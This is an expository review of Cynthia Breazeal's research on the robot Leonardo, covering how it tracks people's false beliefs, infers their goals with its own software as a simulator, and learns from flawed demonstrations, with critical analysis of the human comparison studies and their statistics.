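# Cynthia Breazeal's research on robots that infer human beliefs and intentions

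## What was Breazeal's group trying to build, and why?

Cynthia Breazeal is a roboticist at the MIT Media Lab who works on robots that interact with people socially. In the mid-2000s her group wrote software that let a robot named Leonardo estimate what a nearby person could see, what that person therefore believed, and what the person was trying to do. Leonardo used these estimates to help people who held false beliefs about their surroundings, and to learn tasks from demonstrations that would mislead anyone who took them literally. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to explain and predict behaviour. Breazeal's group also called it mindreading. The wider problem is how a machine can infer what people want from what they do. This is difficult in large part because people make mistakes, and someone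 acting on a false belief can behave in ways that mislead an observer about their goal.

In *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations*, Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues (2006) explained their goal with a case like this. A teacher is showing a robot how to assemble a structure, but a barrier hides one part of it from the teacher, though not from the robot. The teacher fastens everything in view and says the job is done. A robot that learns only from what it observes would probably conclude that the part left loose doesn't matter. The teacher was competent and sincere but lacked a piece of information. The remedy is perspective taking, which means working out what another agent can see, and so what that agent is likely to know. A robot that realizes the teacher couldn't see the loose part can guess that the teacher meant "fasten everything".

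In learning from demonstration, a robot learns a task by watching someone perform it, and it needs examples that suit its learning algorithm. Ordinary users who don't know the algorithm have no particular reason to supply them. Berlin (2008), in *Understanding the Embodied Teacher*, a doctoral thesis from the group, adds that real people also don't provide carefully labelled data, clear reward signals, or obvious signs of when a lesson starts or stops. The group tried to make the robot better at understanding its teachers, so that people could teach it without having to learn more about robots. Breazeal (2004) had already argued that a robot must understand people "in social terms" to be a capable partner.

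### Leonardo and the people who programmed it

Breazeal's group developed Leonardo with Stan Winston Studio, a Californian special-effects company. The robot looked like a film creature, squat and furry with enormous ears. The MIT Media Lab gave its height as about 2.5 feet and counted 69 degrees of freedom (independent ways a part can move), 32 of them in the face, though the group usually counted 65 in its research papers. Leonardo could not walk, and it could handle objects only in simple ways, such as pressing a button. For a test of learning with blocks in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009) had to use a simulated Leonardo on a desktop computer because the physical robot lacked the dexterity. The simulated and physical robots ran the same software.

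Much of the robot's vision came from equipment in the room around it. The robot used one stereo camera behind its head to find people, another overhead to view the workspace, and cameras in its eyes for fine corrections. To track a person's body, the group first used a motion-capture suit, then tracking software, and later reflective markers on people and objects. This made perception much easier, so the results mainly show what a robot can infer when it has fairly clean data about where people and objects are, which is a narrower achievement than inferring people's beliefs and intentions in an ordinary kitchen.

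Leonardo could not speak. It recognized a limited set of spoken phrases and answered with gaze, gesture and facial expression, which is why its face had so many motors. In *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005) tested whether this expressiveness helped people and the robot work together. They asked 21 people to teach Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons and then have it turn them all on. With some participants, the robot's eyes followed pointing gestures, and it looked confused when it failed to parse a phrase. With the others, it mostly stared straight ahead and nodded or shook its head only in reply to direct questions.

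The researchers had 18 usable recordings, nine for each version. People with the expressive robot finished in 101 seconds on average, against 175 with the less expressive one. The less expressive sessions also had twice as many errors on average (six against three), so the time difference partly reflects errors. But in sessions with at most one error, people with the expressive robot were still faster, averaging 64 seconds against 82. The sample is small, but the explanation is plausible. A person who sees that the robot's eyes don't follow a pointing finger knows immediately that the gesture didn't register, instead of finding out later when the robot doesn't know which button to press.

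The core idea of the mindreading work goes back to Jesse Gray's master's thesis, *Goal and action inference for helpful robots using self as simulator* (2004), which Breazeal supervised. Gray proposed that the robot should reuse its own perception, belief and action software to model a person, a design principle the group came to call self-as-simulator. In 2005, the group produced two papers about a robot that helps. Gray and Breazeal's *Toward Helpful Robot Teammates* (2005) was a workshop paper. The group presented its companion, Gray, Breazeal and colleagues' *Action parsing and goal inference using self as simulator* (2005), that August at RO-MAN, a conference on communication between robots and humans.

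In 2006 the group turned to a robot that learns. Breazeal, Matt Berlin, Andrew Brooks, Gray and Andrea Thomaz wrote the paper on ambiguous demonstrations. In a parallel effort, reported in *Perspective Taking* (2006), Berlin, Gray and colleagues compared the robot's learning with that of human subjects. The 2009 article combines the work on helping and learning and is the fullest single account.

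### Two findings about children

The group took both its goals and its tests from developmental psychology. The best-known test involves a false belief, a belief another agent holds that the observer knows to be untrue. The group retells the usual version on MIT Media Lab's *Leonardo* page. Sally and Anne are playing in a room with two containers. Sally puts a toy in one and leaves, and Anne moves it to the other while she is away. The observer has to predict where Sally will look for the toy when she comes back.

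A child who has watched all this knows where the toy is, but must ignore that and answer based on what Sally saw. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original test in 1983. According to *Theory of mind*, a review of such methods by Byom and Mutlu (2013), typically developing children begin to pass at around four, but can't answer questions about what one person thinks another person believes until six or seven.

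Children seem to read intentions a good deal earlier. The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff studied 18-month-olds who watched an adult try to pull one end off a toy dumbbell. Each time the adult's hand slipped, so the infants never saw the end come off. When they got the dumbbell themselves they pulled the end off anyway, and if it was too big for them to hold they tried other ways of removing it. An infant who copied the movements would have copied the slip. Breazeal and colleagues took this as the model for their learner: a demonstration can fail every time and still convey its goal. (Meltzoff was also a co-author of Buchsbaum, Blumberg and colleagues' *A simulation-theory inspired social learning system for interactive characters* (2005), which carries the same approach over to animated characters.)

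With the half-fastened structure, the learner has to notice that the teacher's belief is false, as in the Sally-Anne test, and then infer the intended result despite the flawed performance, as the infants did.

### Why simulation theory appealed to engineers

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people do this. According to theory theory, people reason from general knowledge about how minds work. The main rival, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, is simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by running their own mental processes as if in the other's situation. A simulator can predict where Sally will look by imagining having seen what she saw and noticing where they would look themselves, without using a rule about how people search for toys.

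Simulation theory appeals to robot builders because a working robot already has software that recognizes objects, remembers them and chooses actions. An engineer can run that software again on what the person could see instead of what the robot can see, whereas theory theory requires writing separate software about people. The robot's record of the person's beliefs is also in the same format as its own record, so it can find mistaken beliefs by comparing the two directly, for example when the person believes a button is on but the robot has recorded it as off. Gray and Breazeal reported that they kept getting useful behaviour "for free" from this arrangement.

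When Leonardo acted, its own decision process supplied the object to act on, but it could not see a person's choice of object, so Gray and Breazeal had to add a component to guess it, typically from what lay closest to the person's hand. The principle also assumes, as Berlin acknowledges, that the teacher has a body and mind "like mine". In the 2005 system, the robot could recognize only the small set of actions that it could perform itself.

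### What the group claimed

The most modest claim is an engineering one, that simulation is a good way to organize a robot's software. Gray and Breazeal thought the approach would carry over to other robots if designers kept the parts separable and represented data in a form that allows reasoning backwards from results to causes. A working robot is decent evidence for this kind of claim, at least for one architecture.

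In 2006, Breazeal and colleagues had a more ambitious goal. They described a robot that could "Learn what I mean to teach", a play on the saying "Do as I say, not as I do". The robot has to learn the task the teacher intended, even if the teacher never demonstrates it correctly. They illustrated this with a lesson about coloured buttons, some of which the teacher couldn't see. This one example shows that such learning is possible, but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed with other teachers and tasks.

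Breazeal and colleagues' boldest claim was a scientific one, proposed in 2009, that social robots could be used to test theories of human mindreading. Researchers would give people and a robot the same tasks and see whether the robot's behaviour matched. The group reported a close match on a set of block puzzles, and found that switching off the robot's perspective taking changed what it learned. That comparison supports the idea that people take a teacher's perspective into account, but it doesn't show that they do so by simulation, since a robot with an explicit theory of what people can see might give the same answers. To separate the two theories, someone would have to build both robots and find a task on which they behave differently.

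Breazeal's group acknowledged earlier work by other roboticists. Brian Scassellati, also at MIT, had drawn on psychologists' accounts of how theory of mind develops in children and built some of the early skills into a humanoid robot, such as telling animate from inanimate movement and sharing attention with a person. A robot can have all of these precursor skills and still have no record of what anyone believes. Greg Trafton's team at the Naval Research Laboratory came closer to modeling beliefs. Trafton, Schultz and colleagues (2005) argued in *Perspective-taking with robots* that robots should use representations and reasoning compatible with those of humans, and the team's robots took a person's visual perspective to play hide and seek or to work out which of several objects a speaker meant.

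Breazeal and colleagues said their work was new in two ways. It produced a physical robot that responded appropriately to a partner's false beliefs and unworkable plans, and it used perspective taking about beliefs and goals in a robot's learning. They contrasted this with plan recognition, the branch of AI that infers a person's plan from a sequence of actions. Martha Pollack had complained in 1990 that much of plan recognition treated a plan as just a recipe and ignored the beliefs behind it, so it could not represent a person who was following a sensible plan based on wrong information. Leonardo avoids that problem. Pollack also complained that such systems assume the observer and the actor know the same recipes. Self-as-simulator seems vulnerable to this criticism, because the robot interprets people using its own stock of actions.

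### Does it matter whether simulation theory is true?

*Simulation Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, summarizes an objection to the theory that the philosopher Jane Heal raised in 1994. If one mechanism in the head simulates another of the same kind, the first arguably embodies tacit knowledge of the principles by which such mechanisms work. Theory theorists mostly say that folk psychology is tacit knowledge, so simulation theory would become a version of their view. The reply is that a simulation can succeed without relying on a theory. If its starting states and process are similar enough to the other person's, its output will be similar too.

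Leonardo shows why the line between simulation and theory is hard to draw. The software that forms the robot's beliefs contains no special account of human belief, and the group ran it a second time to model the person's beliefs. But the inputs for the second run pass through a filter that removes whatever the person can't see, using an explicit rule about a cone of vision and the barriers that block it, and that rule is a small theory of human eyesight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* records a related complaint that "simulation" has become a blanket term for many distinct approaches, in which case evidence for one need not support the others.

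Breazeal's group also drew on research into mirror neurons, cells discovered in macaque monkeys in 1992 that fire both when the animal performs an action and when it watches someone else perform one. Vittorio Gallese and Alvin Goldman linked these cells to simulation theory in 1998. Breazeal's group cited that link repeatedly and called the robot's matching of human movements to its own "mirror-neuron inspired". In *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that publications on mirror neurons peaked in 2013, at 307 articles. They quote Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur, who think the mirror-neuron "brand" is losing its appeal, and Luca Bonini and colleagues, who think the field is evolving.

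Recordings from monkeys matter more than publication counts, which mostly track fashion. A 2023 study gives its result in its title, *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails in macaque ventral premotor mirror neurons*. If most of these cells encode the grasps a monkey sees and the grasps it makes differently, it becomes harder to argue that the monkey understands a grasp it sees by re-running its own. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science now describes the connection only as something that "may" happen when people observe actions. In any case, mirror neurons would support only the part of Leonardo's design that recognizes movements. Sally's outdated belief about the toy doesn't show in her movements until she walks to the wrong container.

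Gray and Breazeal had allowed for this in 2005, writing that simulation theory "may or may not hold up" as evidence about the brain accumulates, but that it was a useful tool for designing robots. In 2009, Breazeal, Gray and Berlin made a stronger claim, writing of findings that "reveal how living systems" infer mental states through simulation. The earlier claim has proved sounder, and the engineering never needed the stronger one, because an experimenter can check whether Leonardo's estimate of a person's beliefs is right without knowing how human brains do the same job.

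## How does the robot track what a person believes and wants?

In the group's 2009 experiments on helping, a person watches someone put cookies in box A and chips in box B, then leaves the room. While the person is away, someone swaps the snacks. The person comes back and tries to open box A. The robot, Leonardo, saw the swap, so it should work out that the person wants cookies and that the cookies are now in box B. Its software keeps two records of the room, one built from what the robot has seen and one from what the person has seen, and uses the person's record to interpret the person's movements.

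### From sensor readings to remembered objects

At every time step the robot receives a set of observations, O = {o1, o2, ..., oN}, from its cameras and trackers. An observation is a raw reading, such as a light at a certain position. The software passes each one through a set of small classifiers called percepts, which test for properties like colour, shape and location. Given an observation o, a percept p returns three values:

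p(o) = (m, c, d)

Here, m is how well the observation matches, c is the classifier's confidence, and d is an optional detail such as the exact position. Both m and c are between 0 and 1. The software keeps the result only if m times c exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5.

Several readings can come from one object, so the belief system has to group them. Breazeal and colleagues illustrated this in 2006 with three buttons. The cameras deliver five observations: a red, a green and a blue button, plus one light where the red button is and another where the blue one is. The belief system finds the two closest items, merges them, and repeats this until no pair is closer than a set threshold. Five observations become three remembered objects: a red button that is on, a green one that is off and a blue one that is on. The distance between two items b1 and b2 is a weighted sum:

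D(b1, b2) = Σ wi qi(b1, b2) di(b1, b2)

Each di measures one kind of difference, wi is its weight, and qi is 1 if that measure applies to the pair and 0 if it doesn't. Physical distance usually matters most. A designer can also add a rule that assigns a large difference between hand-shaped and button-shaped things, so that the robot doesn't treat a hand resting on a button as part of the button.

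The group uses "belief" to mean the robot's record of an object, including a history of each property. New readings update existing records through the same merging procedure. The system then deletes a record if every test in a set marks it as stale. The choice of tests matters in the snack room because a closed lid hides the cookies from everyone, and a robot that forgot objects it could no longer see would be unable to reason about them.

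### A second record for the person

To model the person, the robot runs the same belief system again on different input:

O′ = {P(o′) | o′ ∈ O, V(o′) = 1}

V is the visibility filter, which is 1 if an observation lies in the person's view and 0 otherwise. P converts the remaining observations from positions relative to the robot to positions relative to the person. For example, something on the robot's left is on the right of a person sitting opposite. According to Berlin, the cone of vision depends on the person's position and head direction, and the robot can account only for barriers it has detected.

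Before the person leaves the snack room, the robot's own record matches its record of the person's beliefs. During the swap, V is 0 for everything, so only the robot's own record changes. When the person returns, the second record starts receiving readings again, but they show only two closed boxes. The second record therefore correctly lists the boxes as closed but still lists their contents as they were before the swap.

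In 2005, Gray and Breazeal considered and rejected a simpler design that would keep one record and tag each object as visible to the human or not. After the swap, that record would hold "cookies in B, not visible to the human". This captures the person's ignorance of where the cookies are now, but not their mistaken belief that the cookies are in A. The second belief system has its own memory, which keeps the old entry because nothing has overwritten it. This also lets the robot detect when a person's mistake is corrected. In one of the group's examples, a button turns off behind a barrier, and the robot's record of the person's beliefs shows it as on until the person removes the barrier and sees it.

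Designers can change the filter in other ways. Gray and Breazeal suggested that a robot could model a colour-blind person by removing the colour percept from that person's input.

The filter assumes that a person notices everything in view and learns only by sight. If someone in the corridor told the person about the swap, Leonardo would still attribute the old belief to them. Running a whole belief system for each person also takes a lot of computation. Gray and Breazeal warned that it becomes infeasible with more than a few people, and suggested fully modelling only the one or two who matter most at the moment.

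Beliefs about beliefs are harder to track. Suppose the person secretly watches the swap through a window. The person now has a true belief about the cookies, and whoever swapped them has a false belief about what the person believes. Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, classed the 2009 Leonardo system as handling only beliefs about the physical world. Their own robot used a formal logic of how events change what each agent believes, and it could represent beliefs about beliefs to any depth. Gray and Breazeal had pointed out in 2005 that a third record, filtered twice, could model what the person thinks the robot knows. Gray and Breazeal (2014), in *Manipulating Mental States Through Physical Action*, used a later version of their software to influence what people believed. That version allowed nested models but capped them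 at two levels.

### From a movement to a goal

Leonardo's proportions aren't human, so the robot first has to translate the person's movements into its own. It learns to do this in a short session in which the person copies the robot's poses. It can then find the movement in its repertoire that best matches the translated one. In the snack example, that movement is a reach.

People reach for many different things, so the robot needs context, which it gets from its schemas. A schema is a stored unit of behaviour that links preconditions, an action and the goal the action should achieve. Schemas form chains, because the goal of one can be a precondition of the next. For example, taking the cookies requires a clear path to them, which may require opening a box, which may require undoing a lock. Leonardo works down the chain from the goal to its first step when it acts, and up the chain from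 the person's current action when it watches someone.

The robot begins with the schemas that use the movement it has just recognized, and tries to find a target for each. The target must be an object of the right type, close to the person's hand, and present in the person's record. If the robot finds none, it discards the schema. Here the hand is near the lock on box A, so the robot keeps the "unlock" schema. The next schema up requires a box, and a simple rule pairs a lock with a box less than 20 centimetres away, which gives box A. The next requires something to take out of the box. In the person's record, box A holds cookies, so the robot concludes that the person wants cookies. If it had used its own record, it would have concluded that the person wants chips.

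The robot keeps moving up the chain until it has no single valid next step, either because the chain has ended or because it has found no suitable object or several. It therefore infers the furthest goal that is still unambiguous. If the person had seen two different snacks go into box A, the robot would stop at "open box A". After an unseen swap, this could still lead to bad help, since the robot would be helping to open a box that no longer contains what the person wants.

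To help, the robot carries the goal over to its own record by finding an object there with matching properties, in this case a packet of cookies. It then plans from what it knows itself. The cookies are in box B, so it could unlock B, or it could release a matching packet from a dispenser if it has one, and a rule such as "least effort" can settle which. (The caption to the 2009 paper's diagram of this example has the robot dispensing chips. That must be a slip, because the goal it has just inferred is cookies.)

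Breazeal and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses in this part of the design. The robot settles on one goal, and they thought that in more complex settings it would need to hold several hypotheses and assign each a probability. The robot also has no explicit model of how likely an action is to fail. It can detect that a goal hasn't been reached and keep trying, but it can't plan around a motor that works only some of the time. Later researchers have used probabilistic models. For instance, Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi used one in *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction* to detect when a person holds a false belief.

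### Two demonstrations with buttons

The group had tested parts of this system on buttons in 2005. In one demonstration, a person in a motion-capture suit made a pushing movement near a button, and Leonardo inferred that the person wanted it on. If the button stayed off, the robot pressed it. If the button was locked, another press would also have failed, so Leonardo unlocked it and let the person continue. This shows that the robot was pursuing the person's goal and not just repeating the action, but doing so doesn't require a model of what the person believes.

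Gray and Breazeal ran the other demonstration in simulation, where they could easily add barriers that the robot would detect. A barrier hid one of three buttons from a person who had started to turn them all off. Leonardo went through the steps of the task and checked whether it could find a target for each one in the person's record. It couldn't find one for the hidden button, so it pointed at the button to get the person to look around the barrier.

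The person in this case was missing a fact but had no false belief, so a visibility tag would probably have been enough. The snack boxes are a harder test because the person there has a false belief.

### The snack tasks

Breazeal and colleagues built four tasks around the boxes and gave them to the robot and 20 people. Each human participant sat opposite an actor working with the experimenters. The participant had a packet of cookies and a bag of chips within reach, out of the actor's sight, and could hand over one of them. Participants could not talk but could help in any other way. The actor tried lock combinations in order from zero and took 30 to 45 seconds to reach the right one, which gave the participant time to think.

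In Task 1, nobody swaps anything, and the actor tries box B for the chips inside it. In Task 2, the swap happens without the actor seeing it, and the actor tries box A for cookies that are now in box B.

Task 3 adds keys. Boxes A and B are padlocked. The key to A is in plain view, and the key to B is sealed in a third box, C. After a swap that the actor doesn't see, the actor tries to open box C. The participant has to infer that the actor wants the key to B, and therefore the chips that used to be in B.

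Task 4 has two actors, only one of whom sees the swap. Each then returns alone and tries box A, the misinformed actor in Task 4a and the informed one in Task 4b. They make the same movement at the same box but want different snacks.

The table shows how many people out of 20 responded in each way, and what the robot did when it could only point.

| Task | Right snack | Helpful gesture only | Wrong snack | Other or no action | Robot, pointing only |
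|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no swap | 16 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No action |
| 2: unseen swap | 14 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Points to where the snack is |
| 3: unseen swap, keys | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 | Points to the key on the table |
| 4a: misinformed actor | 14 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Points to where the snack is |
| 4b: informed actor | 13 | 1 | 4 | 2 | No action |

(The "other" cases include one person who pried the locked box open and one who worked out the combination and signalled it by hand.)

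When people offered a snack, they chose the right one 70 times out of 79. They offered no wrong snacks in Task 3, which looks the most difficult, and two in the control task. They offered the most wrong snacks in Task 4b, where the actor has no false belief. Several participants said they had trouble remembering where the snacks were and who believed what. That fits the results better than reasoning about false beliefs being the main difficulty, which should have led to more errors in Tasks 2, 3 and 4a than in the others. With 20 people, though, differences of this size could easily be chance.

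Because Leonardo couldn't hand over a snack, the group gave it a remote control that opened either of two small metal boxes beside the actor, one containing cookies and the other chips. With the remote, Leonardo opened the correct box in every task. Without the remote, it pointed in Tasks 2, 3 and 4a, and did nothing in Tasks 1 and 4b, where the actor was already at the right box.

The two-actor task is the most persuasive part. MIT Media Lab's *Social Cognition Overview* names the robot's partners as Matt, who has the false beliefs, and Jesse, who has the correct ones. In the robot's version, the snacks started in the opposite boxes, so Matt wanted chips and Jesse wanted cookies. Both went to the same box, and Leonardo gave each of them the snack they wanted. A robot that looked only at the movement and the box would have had to treat them alike.

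Leonardo opened the cookie box for Jesse even though Jesse was about to get the cookies himself. *MindHelper* (2026) sets a stricter standard for when a robot should step in. Its robot stays silent about a person's false belief until the belief interferes with the task. When a man called David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator.

### Did the robot do better than people?

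Leonardo got every task right and the human participants did not, but this is weak evidence that the robot was better at working out what others believe. Breazeal and colleagues wrote that they had fully expected people to do better and were surprised at how many got the tasks wrong.

The robot had a large perceptual advantage over the human participants. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked the reflective markers to within millimetres, and each actor and object had its own marker pattern, so Leonardo didn't have to recognize a packet of cookies or risk mistaking one person for another. It also didn't have the memory problems that the participants reported. The programmers had written its schemas by hand to cover the relevant boxes, locks and snacks, whereas the participants had to consider everything a stranger might want.

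The scoring also differed slightly. The researchers ranked a person who did nothing near the bottom of their helpfulness scale, but treated the robot's inaction in Tasks 1 and 4b as appropriate. This hardly changes the totals, because only one person did nothing in each of those tasks. A bigger problem is that the paper gives one outcome per task for the robot and omits the number of runs. Leonardo may have succeeded every time or needed several attempts, and without an error rate, its performance can't be compared with the 70 out of 79.

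The group also didn't test the robot on the snack tasks with its record of the person's beliefs switched off, which would have shown how much that record contributed. Using only its own record, the robot would probably still choose correctly in Tasks 1 and 4b, where the actor's beliefs are true, but offer the wrong snack in Tasks 2, 3 and 4a. So three of the five results depend on modelling the person's beliefs, and getting all five right is good evidence that the mechanism works when the perception is this clean.

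Ordinary perception is probably the harder problem. Dissing and Bolander argue that a robot with a correct logic of belief can fail this kind of test only by perceiving something wrongly, such as missing an event or misclassifying an object. Their robot used two depth cameras to track people, who wore no special clothing, but the boxes and the cubes placed inside them still had printed markers. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) addressed more of the problem by estimating a teammate's beliefs from a robot's own observations as the two moved around a household. They tested their methods in a realistic simulation and then extended them to a physical robot.

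## How does the robot learn from a misleading demonstration?

In the snack tasks, Leonardo already knew how boxes and locks worked and only had to figure out what someone wanted. In a lesson, the robot doesn't know the task yet, so any mistake the teacher makes becomes part of the evidence it learns from. To address this, Breazeal and colleagues in 2006 had the robot learn each task twice, once from its own record of the workspace and once from its record of the teacher's beliefs. When the two versions differ, the teacher may have missed something, so the robot asks about it.

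### One demonstration, two versions of the task

The teacher starts and ends a lesson with spoken phrases such as "Task X is done". At the start, the robot saves a snapshot of both records. Each time the teacher or the robot finishes an action, the robot stores that action and any changes in each record. At the end, it compares the first and last snapshots of each record to infer an overall goal. This gives the robot two versions of the task. They contain the same actions, because there was only one demonstration, but their goals can differ.

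The robot stores a goal as two sets of features. Criteria, such as being a button and being green, pick out the relevant objects and stay the same throughout. Expectations, such as being on, are the features that should change. The robot has reached the goal when every object that meets the criteria also meets the expectations.

One demonstration usually fits several goals. A teacher who turns on a green button may care about that button, or about buttons in general. The robot generates the possible goals and ranks each hypothesis h against D, the set of examples it has seen so far:

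P(h|D) ∝ P(D|h) P(h)

Here, P(D|h) is the share of examples in which the observed change is consistent with h. P(h) is the prior, meaning how strongly the robot favours h before it sees any examples. In 2006 the prior favoured specific hypotheses over general ones, judged by how many features they mention. After one example, every remaining hypothesis fits one example out of one, so the prior decides and the robot picks the narrowest. If the teacher then turns on a red button, "turn on the green button" fits only half the examples, and a broader hypothesis can overtake it. (In standard Bayesian inference, P(D|h) would be the probability of seeing these examples if h were true. The robot only counts matches.)

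To find disagreements, the robot takes the goal from the teacher's version and checks it against its own record. It lists as conflicts any objects that meet the goal's criteria but not its expectations. The robot then points at the first object on the list to ask, in effect, "Do we need to take care of this, too?" It repeats the gesture every 45 seconds until the teacher says yes or no. If the teacher says yes, the robot adopts the teacher's version and does whatever remains; otherwise it keeps its own version.

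### The button lesson

In the group's example, one red button, one green button and two blue buttons sit on a table between the robot, Leonardo, and its teacher. Barriers hide both blue buttons from the teacher but not from Leonardo. The teacher wants to teach Leonardo the task "turn all the buttons on".

The teacher presses the green button, the only press needed at that point, and says the task is done. The narrowest goal in both versions is to turn on that button, so they don't conflict yet, but their alternative goals already differ. The teacher's version includes "turn on every button". The robot's own version excludes that goal, because the robot can see two blue buttons that are still off, and includes "turn on the buttons we can both see".

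Leonardo then tries the task, pressing the green button and looking back at the teacher with its ears up. The teacher says "Not quite" and presses another button, which must be the red one because the teacher can't see the blue ones. The best hypothesis in the teacher's version is now "turn on every button", while the best one in the robot's own version is to turn on the buttons they can both see. Under the teacher's goal, two buttons still need pressing. Leonardo points at one of them with a questioning expression. The teacher removes the barrier and confirms that the blue buttons count, and the robot finishes the task.

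Breazeal and colleagues demonstrated Leonardo's behavior but did not run a controlled experiment comparing it with a robot that lacked a record of the teacher's beliefs. They wrote that Leonardo could understand the teacher's intent "without any correct examples". That is true of the teacher's demonstrations, but Leonardo also relied on the teacher to confirm the answer. A robot that pointed at every unlit button in turn would have got the same answer. Perspective taking helps the robot choose which objects to ask about, which saves few questions when there are four buttons but could save many in a cluttered room.

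The group also suggested a harder case, in which a teacher tries to twist a control that needs pushing. They argued that if Leonardo could model that mistake, it could learn to push the control without seeing anyone do so. The visibility filter couldn't model this mistake by itself, because the teacher can see the control but is wrong about how it works.

### What people learned from the same lessons

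Berlin and colleagues ran a study with foam blocks to see whether people also learn from the teacher's perspective, and Breazeal and colleagues reported the full results in 2009. The 41 participants were students and staff at MIT. Twenty sat opposite a live teacher, and 21 saw still images of the same demonstrations with no teacher present.

In Task 1, the teacher put pegs into square blocks with holes. A barrier hid the only blue block from the teacher, who never filled it. A learner who considered what the teacher could see might conclude "fill all the holes", while one who didn't might conclude "fill all but blue".

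In Task 2, the researchers arranged the blocks so that some seemed to belong to the teacher and others to the learner. The teacher placed beads on their own red and green blocks and ignored the learner's blocks. The blocks with beads were also the only triangles, long rectangles and bridges on the table. The rule could therefore be about colour, if only the teacher's blocks counted, or about shape, if all the blocks did.

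In Tasks 3 and 4, the teacher built a row of building-like forms and the word "LiT", and the learner had to make "the same thing". Learners could rotate the figure so that it looked the same to them as it had to the teacher, or copy what they saw from their own side, which left the word backwards.

| Task and group | Perspective-taking rule | Rule that ignores the teacher's perspective | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
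| 1, live teacher | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| 1, still images | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 2, live teacher | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 2, still images | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| 3, live teacher | 12 | 8 | – |
| 3, still images | 0 | 21 | – |
| 4, live teacher | 14 | 6 | – |
| 4, still images | 0 | 21 | – |

The groups differed significantly on every task (p < 0.001). The researchers included Task 3 mainly as a control, to see whether people would rotate something that wasn't writing. Twelve of the 20 did, almost as many as rotated the word.

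Task 1 is the closest to the button lesson, and its result is the weakest. Only six of the 20 people with a live teacher chose "fill all the holes", the perspective-taking rule. Thirteen gave other rules, often based on numbers or spatial arrangement, and hardly agreed with each other. Most of the statistical difference comes from the rule that excluded blue, which one person chose with a live teacher and 12 chose from still images. Watching the teacher seems to have stopped people from thinking that blue was special, but it didn't lead most of them to the rule the teacher meant. For the perspective-taking rule alone, comparing six out of 20 with one out of 21 gives a p-value of about 0.045 on Fisher's exact test, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

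The comparison is also flawed because the two groups saw different things and answered in different ways. People with a live teacher saw each action, could follow where the teacher looked, and answered by performing the task on new blocks. The others saw only the result, from the learner's side, and chose the best match from a set of images. Someone asked to match an image will naturally pick the one that looks the same, which could explain why all 21 did so in Tasks 3 and 4. A better test would give both groups a live teacher and the same way of answering, and vary only whether the barrier blocked the teacher's view. The study shows that people learn different things from a live lesson and from a picture of its outcome, but perspective taking is only one plausible reason for the difference.

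### Did the robot predict what people would do?

The researchers gave the simulated Leonardo the same four tasks. They switched its perspective taking on for comparison with the live lessons and off for comparison with the still images. In every case, the robot favoured the rule most popular with the corresponding group of people. Breazeal and colleagues called its behaviour "surprisingly predictive of human performance".

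The most popular rule is a lenient standard for judging the robot, because only 30% of people with a live teacher chose it in Task 1. Across all four tasks, the robot's preferred rules matched at most 48 of the 80 individual answers from that group, and 66 of the 84 from people shown still images. The robot also couldn't represent numeric or spatial relationships, so it couldn't have produced many of the rules that people gave in Task 1.

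The design also gave the robot few hypotheses to choose from. It ended each task with one likely hypothesis when perspective taking was turned off and two when it was on. Berlin explains that, when it had two, the robot preferred the one constructed from the teacher's perspective. Because the designers had built in that preference, whether the robot matched people depended mostly on whether people shared it. They did in Tasks 2, 3 and 4, and it was the most common choice in Task 1, so the design was a reasonable guess about people. But the robot's agreement with them adds little evidence beyond the human results.

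It isn't clear how the robot managed Task 2. The teacher was ignoring the learner's blocks, but no barrier hid them from the visibility filter. Perhaps the filter's cone of vision was narrow enough to leave them out.

A prediction is more convincing if the system existed before the data. Breazeal and colleagues wrote that they had developed the architecture and the learning software before the human study, but had expanded the robot's hypotheses "to accommodate the tasks" by allowing goals that cover a list of object types, such as "red or green". The robot needed such lists for both of its preferred rules in Task 2, and probably for "all but blue" in Task 1. Berlin's account also places some of the work after the study. He presents the human results, asks whether a robot could show the same differences, and then introduces an algorithm "constructed to answer this question". Most likely,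 the core of the learner came first and the researchers adapted it to tasks they had already designed. Berlin says they had also designed the tasks to suit what the robot could already perceive and infer.

The prior had also changed. In the button lesson it favoured the more specific hypothesis, but in the 2009 version it favoured goals that apply to the broadest classes of object, provided they described those classes as specifically as possible. This could matter in Task 1. The teacher's record contains no blue block, so "fill every block" and a rule listing the other colours both fit the demonstrations perfectly. The older prior seems to favour the list because it mentions more features, whereas the newer one favours "every block", the answer that matched people. Breazeal and colleagues gave no results with the older prior, so we can't tell how much of the match depended on the change.

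None of this undermines the basic mechanism, which led the robot to the rule the teacher intended in Task 1. To support the stronger claim about predicting people, the researchers would have needed to finalize the software before testing it on tasks someone else designed.

### Asking or assuming

Breazeal and colleagues described three ways for a robot to handle a disagreement between its own version and the teacher's. It can ask the teacher which is right (as Leonardo did in the button lesson), assume that the teacher's is right (as Leonardo did in the block tasks), or trust its own.

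Assuming that an omission was unintended is quicker than asking, but it fails if the teacher left something out on purpose. The teacher may have learned about the blue block before the robot started watching, and may want it left empty. The robot's record of the teacher's beliefs would not include the block, so the robot would fill it unless it asked first and the teacher said no.

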